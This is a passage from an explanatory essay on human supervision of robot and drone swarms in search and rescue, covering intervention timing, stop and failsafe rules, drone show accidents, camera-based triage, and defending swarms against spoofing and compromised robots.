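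In a real mission, the operator also has to work out whether the swarm is settling or failing. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* proposes judging this by the time since the last order, how well the robots' direction matches the intended one, and how closely they keep together. The trend matters more than any single reading. In the example, the group should be 50 metres wide after 20 seconds. If it is still 150 metres wide then, something is preventing the drones from closing up, and waiting longer will not help.

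At Docklands, the number of drones with errors rose from 45 to 123 in half a minute, and to more than 250 within the next minute. Under the instructions, pilots only had to monitor a drone that was out of position and recall it if the gap kept growing. That is sensible for one drone, but when many drift at once, the drift probably has a common cause. A team could add a rule for the whole group, such as stopping the launch when more than 5 percent are out of position. The first 45 drones with errors were 9 percent of the group, enough to trigger this rule.

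### Experience and interruptions

Beginners tend to intervene too soon. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (January 2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise one simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Each person could intervene once per tunnel system, by giving the robot a point to drive to. Everyone watched the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnels the robot explored.

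The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored more with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference overall and sometimes reduced the area covered. On one map, leaving the robot alone worked better than intervening. The robot's real mistake on that map came late in the run, when it went back down a tunnel it had already explored, and only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

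Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Among the 19 who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, intermediates at 4.2 and experienced participants at 6.8. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

The study involved a single robot, so it did not test neglect benevolence in a swarm. Its statistical tests appear to treat each person's four attempts as if they came from different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Still, a team could reasonably show new operators how long the swarm usually takes to recover by itself, and have robots request help when recovery takes longer.

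An operator who is doing something else may notice a problem late. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 39 people watch video from either four or nine robots and report any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. Each participant did this for two minutes without interruptions, two minutes with occasional questions about a faulty robot, and two minutes with occasional messages to retype.

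People watching nine robots missed more faults and took longer to report them than those watching four. Interruptions had no significant effect on either measure, but they raised workload, and messages raised it more than questions about the robots did. Participants also found it harder to return to the robots after a message.

The finding on response time is not very reassuring, because Dahiya and colleagues did not count time spent on an interruption. If a robot stopped five seconds into a message that took 20 seconds to type, they started timing the response 15 seconds late, which left out the delay that matters to a rescue team. They recommend postponing unrelated tasks and perhaps giving monitoring and fault correction to different people. For example, a colleague could answer the radio while the operator waits for a group to settle.

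### How far a robot travels before it stops

Some interventions cannot wait, and even then the swarm doesn't stop at once. Suppose a helicopter is approaching and the operator orders a group to stop. The farthest drone is out of direct radio range, so the order reaches it through 12 relays of 0.25 seconds each. That takes 3 seconds, in which a drone moving at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres:

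$$d = v\,n\,t = 10 \times 12 \times 0.25 = 30 \text{ metres}$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed, $n$ the number of relays and $t$ the time each one takes. Braking adds 10 metres if the drone slows by 5 metres per second every second. The drone's confirmation takes another 3 seconds to travel back, so the operator waits at least 6 seconds to learn that the order arrived.

Messages also get lost. If each relay has a chance $p$ of failing and every robot tries $k$ times, the chance that the order gets through the whole chain is

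$$P = (1 - p^k)^n$$

If each try has a 10 percent chance of failing and each relay gets only one try, the order reaches the last drone 28 percent of the time. With three tries per relay, it arrives almost 99 percent of the time but can take up to 9 seconds, during which the drone flies 90 metres. A real swarm usually does better than a single chain because an order can travel by several paths. But if the wind has carried six drones out of range of all the others, retries will not reach them.

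When a drone doesn't confirm a stop order, the operator can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. It is safest to assume the drone is still moving, so a helicopter should stay away from everywhere the drone could have reached. The operator can repeat a stop order without harm, because a robot that has already stopped will stay stopped, but repeating an order such as "move 20 metres north" could send some robots twice as far as others.

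### Rules that work without the operator

Because a stop order may never arrive, each robot needs onboard rules for losing contact, running low on power and approaching a forbidden area. To detect lost contact, the base can send a short signal every second, and a robot that misses several in a row treats contact as lost.

The number of missed signals in a row that stops a drone is a trade-off between needless stops and slow reactions. If a hundred drones each miss 10 percent of signals at random, a limit of three will needlessly stop a drone somewhere in the swarm about every 11 seconds. A limit of five will do so about every 18 minutes, but a drone that has lost contact will then fly for five seconds, or 50 metres, before it reacts. In practice, missed signals come in clusters, for instance when a drone is behind a building, so a team has to measure them on site. A drone could also react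 in stages, by slowing after three missed signals, holding position after five and going home after a minute.

A low-battery rule must account for the journey back. A drone 600 metres from base that flies at 10 metres per second gets home in one minute in still air. Against a headwind of 5 metres per second, it needs two minutes, so a drone following a fixed rule such as "return with 90 seconds of power left" would run out of power on the way. The drone also needs a rule for when the return fails. In January 2023, two drones in a group of 600 in Sydney ran low on power and did not come back when ordered home, according to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database.

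Each drone needs an onboard map of forbidden areas because, once it loses contact, operators cannot warn it that a helicopter is using the hospital roof. At Docklands, a drone that crossed the boundary turned back automatically, and its motors shut off if it stayed outside. The crew could accept the shutoff because boats kept the public out of the water below, but a drone falling onto an inhabited street could kill someone.

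These rules can conflict. The shortest way home may cross the forbidden area, or a drone may lack the power to go round it. The team therefore has to rank the rules before launch, for example by putting the safety of people and other aircraft above saving the drone. The robots must also recognise a forged stop order, or an intruder could stop the whole search.

### No single safe way to stop

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a stop in a safe state, but whether a state is safe depends on where the system stops.

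Hovering suits a short pause in calm, clear air. It leaves every other option available and lets the drones resume quickly. But it drains their batteries, and it fails if the wind is too strong or a drone cannot determine its position.

Landing a drone directly below its current position ends the flight before the battery runs out. This works over a field or an empty car park, but not over floodwater, a busy road or people waiting for rescue. The drone must also be able to descend slowly, and a badly damaged one may not be.

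Returning home saves the equipment and suits a single drone or a small group with a clear path, but it is risky for a whole swarm. The Aviation Safety Network records that in May 2023, 638 drones completed a test display near Bath, England, without trouble, then switched to return-home mode and collided while out of formation. Staggering the returns reduces the danger but takes time. If a base can receive one drone every five seconds, the last of sixty needs about five extra minutes of battery.

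Switching off the motors is the last resort for a flying drone. One travelling at 10 metres per second at a height of 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds to fall and lands roughly 45 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. Shutting a drone down makes sense when letting it fly on would be more dangerous, as when a runaway drone is heading for an airport. For wheeled robots, switching off the motors is usually the simplest safe way to stop, although a robot could roll down a slope or block a staircase that firefighters need. A rescue boat without power drifts with the current.

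The kill switch also has to work. The ATSB's *Accredited Representative to UK AAIB into the loss of control* describes a 2019 accident at Goodwood, England, in which a pilot lost control of a large prototype drone and pressed the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, entered airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick, and crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out. Sterz and colleagues would call that switch a pseudo-option. Before launch, a team should test every way of stopping the swarm, both with the radio link working and with it cut.

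A single "stop" button can still be useful if the software turns it into a suitable action for each robot. Drones over the car park might land, those over the river might fly to the nearest bank, and the wheeled robots might brake where they are. The team has to choose these responses beforehand, because nobody can work them out for a hundred robots in three seconds.

### The Vivid Sydney failure

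On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during Star-Bound, a Vivid Sydney festival show over Cockle Bay in Darling Harbour. The ATSB (2026) records collisions with water and ground, and no injuries. Six of the drones landed on boardwalks and a bridge, and the organisers cancelled all the remaining drone shows, as Cove reported in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*.

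The show's operator, Skymagic, said that a technical issue had led some drones "to enact failsafe landing procedures in response to compromised positional accuracy", according to LBC (2026). Skymagic said all 89 had landed in the water, but LBC also quotes a harbour worker who heard drones smash onto a concrete marina 20 metres away. News accounts blamed radio interference, but the cause is unconfirmed. The ATSB classifies the accident partly as a data-link problem and planned to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

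Like the Docklands display, this was a preprogrammed show, not an autonomous swarm, so the accident is no evidence that local coordination fails. It is relevant to swarms because they also need onboard rules. If Skymagic's account is right, at least some of the drones came down because a rule worked as programmed but did not ensure that they landed somewhere safe.

Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, argue that an autonomous aircraft in trouble must find possible landing places, judge which carries the least risk and guide itself there. A rescue team can make this easier by marking safe landing places on the drones' maps before launch. But a drone that no longer knows its own position can make little use of a map, so it also needs a way to see what is below it, such as a downward-facing camera and software that recognises people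 and water.

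## Running a search-and-rescue mission

A rescue team has to settle many things before its drones take off, including where they can land safely. Suppose a river floods a campsite at night. Of the 60 people on the register, 53 have reached the road and seven are missing. The fire service sends an operator, a mission commander and twenty drones with heat and colour cameras. The table follows this mission from the request to the handover.

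| Step | What the swarm does | What the operator checks | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Runs self-tests on the ground | The commander's purpose, limits and end time | The drones stay in their cases while agencies argue about who can approve the flight |
| Airspace clearance | Loads height limits and forbidden areas | Every drone has the current map | A helicopter pilot arrives without knowing about the drones |
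| Search priorities | Turns the commander's order of areas into routes | The routes match the latest list of missing people | Drones search for people who are already safe |
| Launch | Takes off in small groups | Each group is clear before the next one leaves | Drones block one another and waste their batteries |
| Wide search | Divides up the area and films it | Gaps, failed attempts and stuck drones | A wood counts as searched although the cameras could not see through the trees |
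| Checking finds | Keeps the spot in view and sends another drone | The images, before a crew sets out | A real casualty waits behind a hundred false alarms |
| Guiding responders | Follows the casualty and films the route | The crew has a current position | The crew goes to where the person was ten minutes ago |
| Changing priorities | Moves drones to the new area | The drones confirm, and unfinished areas go back on the list | Nobody returns to a half-searched field |
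| Closing the search | Flies home in groups and uploads its data | Every drone and open alert has an explanation | The next team never learns what the drones missed |

### Before launch

Getting permission can take longer than getting the drones ready. A glacier collapse sent a flood through two Nepalese valleys on 26 August 2026, and the government asked drone operators that day to coordinate with district offices. DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026) reports that a group of pilots, soldiers and police did not test a heavy-lift drone until 29 August, when they flew 59 kilograms of supplies across a river. The authorities had still not decided whether to make such flights part of the official relief effort, although Nepal's Armed Police Force was already delivering supplies by drone. A fire service can avoid some of this delay by agreeing with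 other agencies beforehand who may authorise a swarm.

Flying drones below 60 metres and helicopters above 150 metres keeps them apart until a helicopter has to descend to winch someone up. The team therefore needs a rule for clearing drones from the airspace below before the helicopter descends.

To set search priorities, planners can compare the chance of a find per minute of searching:

$$V = \frac{p\,d}{t}$$

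Here $p$ is the chance that a missing person is in the area, $d$ the chance that the cameras would detect them there, and $t$ the search time in minutes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one of the missing campers is in the car park, where drones would detect 90 percent of people and need five minutes to search. That gives a 3.6 percent chance of a find per minute. The camper is twice as likely to be in the wood, but the drones would need half an hour there and detect only 30 percent of people through the trees, which gives 0.4 percent per minute. The drones should therefore start with the car park. Meanwhile, the commander can send a team into the wood on foot so that people under trees are not always searched for last.

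At launch, the operator can test the detector by having a firefighter lie in the wet grass nearby. If the first group of drones flies over the firefighter without sending an alert, the rest should stay on the ground until someone finds out why.

### Human help in 16 robot searches

During the search, the operator has to decide how much to steer the robots. The HARIS simulator comparison has no published scores, but *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for real robots in 16 missions adapted from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. In that competition, which ended in September 2021, teams sent robots through tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, ropes and heated mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for identifying an object correctly and reporting its position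 to within five metres.

Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could command the robots and use their data during a run, so a team could not give every robot its own driver. The robots had to explore largely by themselves. The organisers also limited the number of reports. In the final, teams had 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so a supervisor who hoped to find everything could make only five mistakes.

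Robinson and colleagues worked with the CSIRO Data61 team, which had tied for the top score in the final but placed second on the tie-breaker. They first reanalysed four one-hour runs in Australian caves. The team had correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. Robots had detected 14 of the 16, and operators had spotted the other two on the map. The operators had steered by joystick for less than nine minutes of the four hours, which raised the question of whether the robots needed operators.

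The other twelve missions were a controlled experiment on a test site in Brisbane. Each lasted half an hour and had 16 hidden objects. The two operators had each done about 100 runs before. They worked with three robots, or four in one pair of missions, some with tracks and others with legs. In half of the missions, the operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other half, called "full autonomy", the robots chose where to go, but the operator still checked every detection.

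| Missions | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

Robinson and colleagues report a total of 81 for robots alone, apparently because they include two objects that the operator identified after time ran out.

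Seven of the eleven extra finds came from missions 5 and 6, where a new obstacle had narrowed a passage. The robots got stuck there and missed the area beyond when they explored alone, but got through when an operator steered them. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with an operator and 72 without. Operators also sent robots to branches the robots had overlooked and saved time by taking shortcuts. The robots detected the mannequin "survivor" in all twelve missions, whether or not an operator was steering them.

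Directing the robots took operators' attention away from what the robots had found. Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a detection when they were directing, compared with 68 when they were not. They then took another 101 seconds to submit it, compared with 31. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the image for more than ten minutes and reported it almost 14 minutes into the run. The operators had not been trying to minimise this delay, which could be fatal in a real rescue.

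The order of the missions may explain part of the difference in speed. Operators always directed the robots first, so they had already seen most of the objects when they watched the robots explore the same layout on their own. The experiment also had only two operators. Safety staff walked behind the robots with emergency stops and dealt with two safety problems when an operator was directing and three when the robots were on their own, which is too few to compare.

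Both operators said watching the robots had increased their trust in them. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the robots, took control and rolled them over, damaging the hardware. The operators' comments support stepping in only when a robot is plainly stuck or a whole area is being neglected.

These were small teams rather than large swarms, though the robots shared maps and bid for tasks, as robots in a swarm may. An operator who can notice that one of three robots has stopped behind a chair would probably miss it among a hundred. One operator thought four robots would be the limit for half an hour on that course.

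### Checking possible finds

Most alerts in a wide search are false, even with a good detector, because most images show nobody. Suppose the drones over the campsite take 10,000 images, of which five show a person, each a different one. The detector recognises 90 percent of the people and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the empty images:

$$5 \times 0.9 + 9{,}995 \times 0.01 = 4.5 + 99.95 \approx 104 \text{ alerts}$$

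Only four or five of the 104 alerts are real. The operator needs about 35 minutes to check them all at 20 seconds each. If the alerts are in random order, a casualty waits more than 17 minutes on average before the operator looks at the image.

The CSIRO team had the same problem in the Subterranean Challenge. Its detectors raised many false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings, but with stricter settings they would have missed too many objects. For the final, the team programmed each robot to track an object's position and combine repeated detections of it. A warm rock that appears in eight overlapping images then produces one alert for the operator instead of eight.

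A second robot can also check each alert. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the people it revisits and repeats 10 percent of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate is higher than in the first search because these objects have already triggered a false alarm once. The table compares this with searching the whole area again using a different sensor, assuming the two sensors make independent errors.

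| Method | Alerts | People among them, on average | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 104 | 4.5 of 5 | 35 minutes |
| Second look at each alert, keeping only those it confirms | 14 | 4.05 of 5 | 5 minutes |
| Second search of the whole area, keeping alerts from either | 204 | 4.95 of 5 | 68 minutes |

The second look saves the operator half an hour but nearly doubles the expected number of missed people, from 0.5 to 0.95. It can wrongly dismiss an alert for a real person, who may have crawled under a tree since the first image. It also cannot find anyone who never triggered an alert. The results may be worse than these figures if both drones carry the same camera and point it straight down, since the drones will tend to make the same mistakes. A second look from a lower angle is more useful.

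Revisiting alerts also takes time. If each visit lasts a minute, five drones need about 21 minutes to revisit 104 alerts, and they cannot search new ground during that time.

It is safer to use the second look to reorder the queue than to delete alerts from it. The operator checks the 14 confirmed alerts first, which takes five minutes, then the other 90. Nearly all the people the detector found get quick attention, and those the second robot rejected still get checked.

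### Judging injuries from the air

After the operator confirms a find, medics want to know how urgently the person needs help. A camera can estimate heart rate from slight changes in the colour of the face as blood flows through it. In *For Heart Rate Assessments from Drone Footage in Disaster Scenarios*, Mösch, Barz and colleagues (2023) tried this with 18 healthy volunteers who sat five metres from a hovering drone. The researchers recorded each person twice for 30 seconds. Some volunteers exercised hard beforehand to raise their heart rate.

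Twelve of the 36 recordings were unusable. In six, strong wind moved the drone so much that the camera lost the face for too long, and in the other six the face was overexposed. The root-mean-square error of 14.3 beats per minute that Longo quotes therefore covers only the 24 usable recordings. This measure gives large errors more weight than a simple average would.

The range of errors matters more for triage. About 95 percent of readings were within 28 beats per minute of the true rate, so a casualty with a heart rate of 130 could get a reading of 102. If a protocol gave priority to people with readings above 120, that casualty would not get it.

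Mösch and colleagues argue that medics often need to know only whether a heart rate is above or below a threshold. A rough estimate is enough for that unless the rate is close to the threshold. The error fell to 11.4 beats per minute with a steady picture and good exposure, and rose to 19.3 with neither, which the researchers accept is too much for triage. They also expect blood, dirt and covered faces to cause problems. The method tends to be less accurate on darker skin, but most of the volunteers were white, so the researchers could not measure how much less accurate.

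Similar methods work much better indoors. In *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting*, webcams and phones obtained a heart rate in 278 of 333 attempts, with an error of 1.62 beats per minute. The patients and equipment were different, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty comes from filming outdoors from a moving drone. Pająk, Przybyło and Augustyniak (2023), in *Touchless Heart Rate Monitoring from an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Using Videoplethysmography*, wrote that no method then measured heart rate well enough even for triage of victims who were hard to reach. Cameras and software may have improved since, but before relying on them, a rescue team should ask for tests on injured people in bad weather.

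The display should show "no reading" when the measurement fails, and a missing reading should never lower a casualty's priority. Longo recommends that tests of triage systems count missed people, unusable readings and casualties whose priority order is reversed, because an average error hides all of these.

Even with accurate readings, someone has to decide how far software may rank the casualties. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They asked 21 people without medical training to play a hospital doctor in a pandemic. Participants had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, a ward or home, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available. After a round on their own, they tried three ways of working with an AI:

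- The AI gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant handed some of the patients over to the AI.
- The participant gave the AI instructions beforehand, and it decided about everyone.

Participants felt more engaged, had more control and followed the ethical guidelines better when they took advice from the AI or handed over only some of the patients than when it decided about everyone. They felt less morally burdened when it decided about everyone. The researchers had programmed the AI with each participant's stated values, such as whether age should count, but capturing those values in advance was evidently not enough to keep participants in control.

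The experiment took place on laptops, and a single medical expert judged which decisions met the guidelines, so it is only indirect evidence about triage in a flooded field. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* had a similar result with 72 people in simulated firefighting, where moral trust and meaningful human control were higher when the AI was less autonomous. At the campsite, a medic could let software handle people who are walking and waving, and use its advice when deciding about everyone else. The medic's relief at having fewer hard decisions would be a poor measure of whether this works.

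### Guiding responders

While a boat crew is on its way, one drone should keep the casualty in view and another should film the route. Someone in the water keeps drifting, so the crew needs the time of the last sighting and the direction and speed of the current.

Firefighters already use robots inside buildings. According to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, data from the robots' sensors help them decide whether to send people in, change tactics or evacuate. But people mostly operate these robots by remote control, so each robot needs far more attention than one in a swarm should.

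Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, break down a simulated rescue into what the operator sees, decides and does. The operator spots a survivor through a ground robot's camera, marks the position and turns on heat sensors to look for others. When the robot reaches debris on the way to the survivor, the operator backs the robot away, saves time by choosing another route without the drone's help, and steers slowly around the debris.

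That choice could easily lose time, because the new route might also be blocked, which a drone overhead could have shown. Prem Maben and colleagues want software to recognise what the operator is trying to do, so that the drone can offer such help unprompted. They report no trial of this yet, and the simulation has only one drone and one ground robot. With twenty drones, offers of help would need a limit, or they would become another stream of alerts.

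### Changing priorities and closing the search

Two of the missing campers call from a hotel, and a driver reports a van in the river. The commander makes the van the top priority, and the operator sends six drones there. Before the drones leave, the software should record which parts of their current area they have not finished searching.

A search that finds nobody also changes the priorities. If $p$ was the chance that a person was in an area and $d$ the chance of detecting them there, the chance that they are there after an unsuccessful search is

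$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

The chance that the camper was in the wood, $p$, was 40 percent, and the detection rate there, $d$, was only 30 percent. An unsuccessful search reduces that chance to 32 percent, so the wood remains a likely place. If the software wrongly used the 90 percent detection rate for open ground, it would calculate 6 percent, and the commander might send everyone elsewhere. The operator therefore has to check that the detection rate suits the ground, the light and the weather.

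The commander can close the search when the team has accounted for all the missing people, or when continuing would put rescuers at more risk than the remaining chance of a rescue justifies. Flat batteries or a high coverage figure should not end the search automatically. If the search will continue at dawn, the handover should list the areas the drones covered, when they covered them and how well they could see, as well as unresolved alerts and crashed drones. The incoming team should repeat the most important gaps back to the outgoing team.

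The operator may also need support. Longo cites research finding that physical distance does not reliably protect remote drone operators from distress. They may watch a casualty closely for an hour without being able to help, and may feel remorse even if they made no mistake, so a debrief that covers only errors would miss their distress.

### Rescue drones in 2025 and 2026

Some rescue services now use drones routinely. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025, with volunteer pilots (Trong-Johansen and Huse, *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, 2026). In June 2026, an ambulance service in Connecticut used drones, dogs and medics to help find a missing autistic man alive (EMS1, *Conn. EMS uses drones, K-9 to find missing man*, 2026).

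On 10 June 2026, police in Port St. Lucie, Florida, were testing a new drone programme when a drone located a missing autistic woman before she could enter a body of water, as Sutton reported in *Port St. Lucie's new police drone program locates missing autistic woman* (2026). A single success on the first day is weak evidence of how often the drone would miss someone.

The response to the Himalayan flood of August 2026 used more drones. Nepal's police sent four for search and rescue. Across the border in Tibet, China's fire and rescue service had 47 drones and 681 firefighters in Gyirong County by the next evening. DroneXL reports, citing the manufacturer's figures, that a large uncrewed aircraft overhead served as a mobile-phone mast and carried 661 calls in its first hours there. Each of the 47 drones may have had its own pilot, so the count doesn't show that anyone controlled several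 at once.

These reports are evidence that drones help in rescues, but not that swarms do, because none describes drones dividing up a search among themselves. The evidence of coordination comes from demonstrations such as the CCAST and RISE exercises, where the robots looked for printed tags, and the Brisbane experiment, where they looked for mannequins. To document a swarm rescue, a rescue service would need to publish how many drones flew at once, how they divided the area, what the operator ordered them to do and whom they failed to find.

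## Defending a robot swarm against cyberattack

Everything an operator learns about a search, and every order the drones receive, passes through software and radio signals that an attacker may interfere with. Some of the most dangerous attacks leave the display looking normal. For example, an attacker could make a drone report an occupied house as empty, which can end the search for the people inside.

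### What an attack takes away

The table lists five targets in a flood search. Its right-hand column uses tracking and tracing, together with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

| Target | What could happen | Which condition of control fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's orders | Drones follow a forged order to leave a street | Tracking, because the swarm responds to an intruder's reasons |
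| The robots' reports | The map shows an unsearched house as empty | Epistemic access |
| The robots' sense of position | Drones search one street and record it as another | Epistemic access, and tracking of the facts |
| The links between robots | A recall order never arrives | Causal power |
| A robot's software | A drone ignores orders while its status looks normal | Causal power and epistemic access, and tracing if nobody responsible still understands what the drone can do |

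Position is especially hard to protect. An attacker can jam satellite-navigation signals or spoof them, which means imitating them so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that civilian operators mostly lack access to satellite signals that a receiver can authenticate, and reports that spoofing interfered with a mission by US border-protection drones near Mexico. Jamming brought down 46 drones at a Hong Kong show in 2018, according to a newspaper report cited in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026).

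### Signed orders and limited permissions

To authenticate an order, the base adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the order and a secret key. Each robot can check the code, but nobody can produce a valid one without the key. Orders also need a serial number and an expiry time, so that robots reject an old order if someone resends it. Because robots can check who sent an order, they do not need to reject one just for being unusual.

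An intruder at the operator's workstation could give any order a valid signature, so a team might require a second signature from the mission commander for orders such as changing the forbidden areas. An order to hold position should need only one signature, because it may be urgent.

Limiting each robot's permissions reduces the damage that one compromised robot can do. A search drone needs to report sightings and relay messages, but not to land other drones or redraw the search area. If the other drones reject such orders from it, an attacker who takes it over cannot ground the swarm, though they can still falsify the search of one street.

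### Checking robots against one another

A compromised robot can still sign false reports with its own valid key. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, therefore had simulated robots check one another's reports while they followed a moving target. A robot sent out an "accusation" against another in any of four cases:

- The report had arrived from farther away than a message could have travelled in the time.
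- The accuser was close enough to see the reported target and saw nothing.
- The accuser could see the target somewhere it could not have reached since the report.
- Two reports from the same robot implied that the target had moved impossibly fast.

Checks like these need some evidence that the attacker does not control. If spoofing shifts every drone's calculated position 200 metres east, the distances between the drones still look right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and proposes absolute anchors as the defence. An anchor could be a radio beacon at a surveyed point, or a church that the drone's camera can match to the map.

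### How many false reports a vote can survive

Suppose seven drones look at a footbridge that has collapsed, and the swarm accepts the majority's answer. Two compromised drones report that it is standing. The other five report that it is down, so the vote is correct by five to two. It would survive a third false report, but with four the swarm would send a rescue crew to a bridge that isn't there. To outvote $F$ false reports, a group needs

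$$n \geq 2F + 1$$

members. Honest mistakes count towards $F$ as well. If two drones are compromised and two more have mist on their lenses, the answer is wrong by four to three. Each drone must also have only one vote, so the swarm needs a way to stop one attacker from posing as ten drones.

For measurements such as water depth, robots can use a related method called W-MSR, in which each robot discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values it receives and averages the rest. Wardega and colleagues point out that designers must choose $F$ beforehand, and that at least $F+1$ reliable robots must observe a change before the group accepts it. This is a serious drawback in a rescue because the true report can be the outlier, as when one drone sees a hand at an attic window and six others see only the roof. Voting suits questions that several robots can answer equally well, such as whether a bridge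 is standing. A lone sighting of a person should go to the operator no matter how many other drones saw nothing.

### Isolating suspect robots

Wardega and colleagues use accusations to build a list of robots whose reports the others ignore. In their example with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, robots 1 and 6 are compromised and report the target in false places. Robot 0 travels to the place robot 1 reported, finds nothing, and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3, which has seen the real target, accuses both compromised robots.

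The other robots can't tell which accusations are true, because a compromised robot can make accusations too. But if reliable robots never accuse one another, every accusation must involve at least one compromised robot. The software finds the largest set of accusing pairs in which no robot appears twice, which here is robots 0 and 1 and robots 3 and 6. It then blocks the reports of all four, which removes the false sightings but also robot 3's true one.

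This method can block at most one reliable robot for each compromised one. In a simulation with 200 reliable and 100 compromised robots, it blocked every compromised robot after 200 or 400 time steps (the paper gives both figures). W-MSR did worse. With $F$ set to 100, information about the target's movements could not spread, and with $F$ set to 15, the compromised robots kept their influence.

The assumption that reliable robots make no false accusations is a strong one, since a drone with a dirty lens could accuse another drone that really had seen someone. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) argues that it is often impossible to distinguish a fault from an attack, because a robot with broken wheels looks the same as one that has stopped deliberately. Its system therefore lets robots regain their reputation if they recover. Cui notes in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault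 Detection* that voting by neighbours can also label a robot defective when it is only suffering from another robot's fault.

The problem is harder when robots can join during a mission, for example when a second agency brings its own drones. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested swarms that vote to expel members. Twelve simulated robots estimated how much of a floor was white. Each robot with voting rights submitted a list of suspects, and the swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. Newcomers had to supply either one or ten valid estimates before they could vote.

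In one test, two hostile robots joined a healthy swarm at intervals, and two more joined after every removal. With the one-estimate rule, hostile robots voted out the original members and could eventually make up the whole swarm. With the ten-estimate rule, their share rose as high as 80 percent but fell below 33 percent after the researchers stopped adding them. Across the experiments, swarms under both rules also expelled some reliable robots, and hostile robots were generally harder to identify when their estimates were only slightly wrong.

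Such votes could take a drone away from an operator who needs it. Zakir and colleagues suggest that if robots ever vote on their own rules, a delay before each change takes effect would let a human supervisor reject it. Expulsions need a similar safeguard that shows the operator which drone the swarm has voted to ignore and why, and lets the operator restore it.

### A separate way to recall the swarm

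If an attacker controls the main command system, the operator needs another way to bring the drones back. Each drone can carry a small second receiver that has its own radio frequency and key and connects directly to the flight controls. This receiver accepts only a few orders, such as hold, return and land, so engineers can test it thoroughly.

It won't help if jamming covers both frequencies or if the attacker controls the flight software itself. Returning home is also unsafe under spoofing, because a drone whose calculated position is off by 200 metres may land 200 metres from the base. In that case, the operator may do better to hold the drones in place while their cameras find a landmark or a clear landing place.

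### CAGE Challenge 3

Software may have to respond to an attack before the operator knows about it. CAGE Challenge 3, a public competition, tested this by asking entrants to protect a drone network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge as part of a series meant to advance autonomous cyber defence.

The network was a simulated group of 18 drones relaying messages for people at a disaster site. Every drone left the factory with hidden malware that the defenders could not fully remove. At any step, the malware could activate on a drone, displace the drone's defence program and take control. It then spread to neighbouring drones, flooded the network with traffic, or blocked or intercepted messages.

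In *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023), each defence program could observe whether its last action had worked, which drones it was blocking, and whether there were signs of an attack on its own drone or in the network traffic. It could also observe the positions of nearby drones and how many programs had control on each, and it could send its neighbours very short messages. At each step, it chose one of 56 actions. It could remove an intruder from its own drone if the intruder had not yet gained full control, retake another drone, block or unblock a drone's traffic, or wait. Some actions could fail. Retaking a drone, for instance, worked 75 percent of the time.

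A team lost a point for every message that someone blocked or intercepted or that failed to arrive. Each drone sent one message in each of 500 steps, so scores ran from 0 down to −9,000. Neither side controlled where the drones flew. These are average scores over 1,000 runs, with the approximate share of messages that failed:

| Defence | Average score | Failed messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292.1 | 92% |
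| Learned, without messages between drones | −7,617.8 | 85% |
| Simple rule: each drone only removes intruders from itself | −7,396.8 | 82% |
| Learned, with messages between drones | −6,745.3 | 75% |
| Canary and whistle rules | −1,577.7 | 18% |
| Mixed team of 7 rule-based and 11 learned programs | −1,487.9 | 17% |
| No malicious software at all | −355.3 | 4% |

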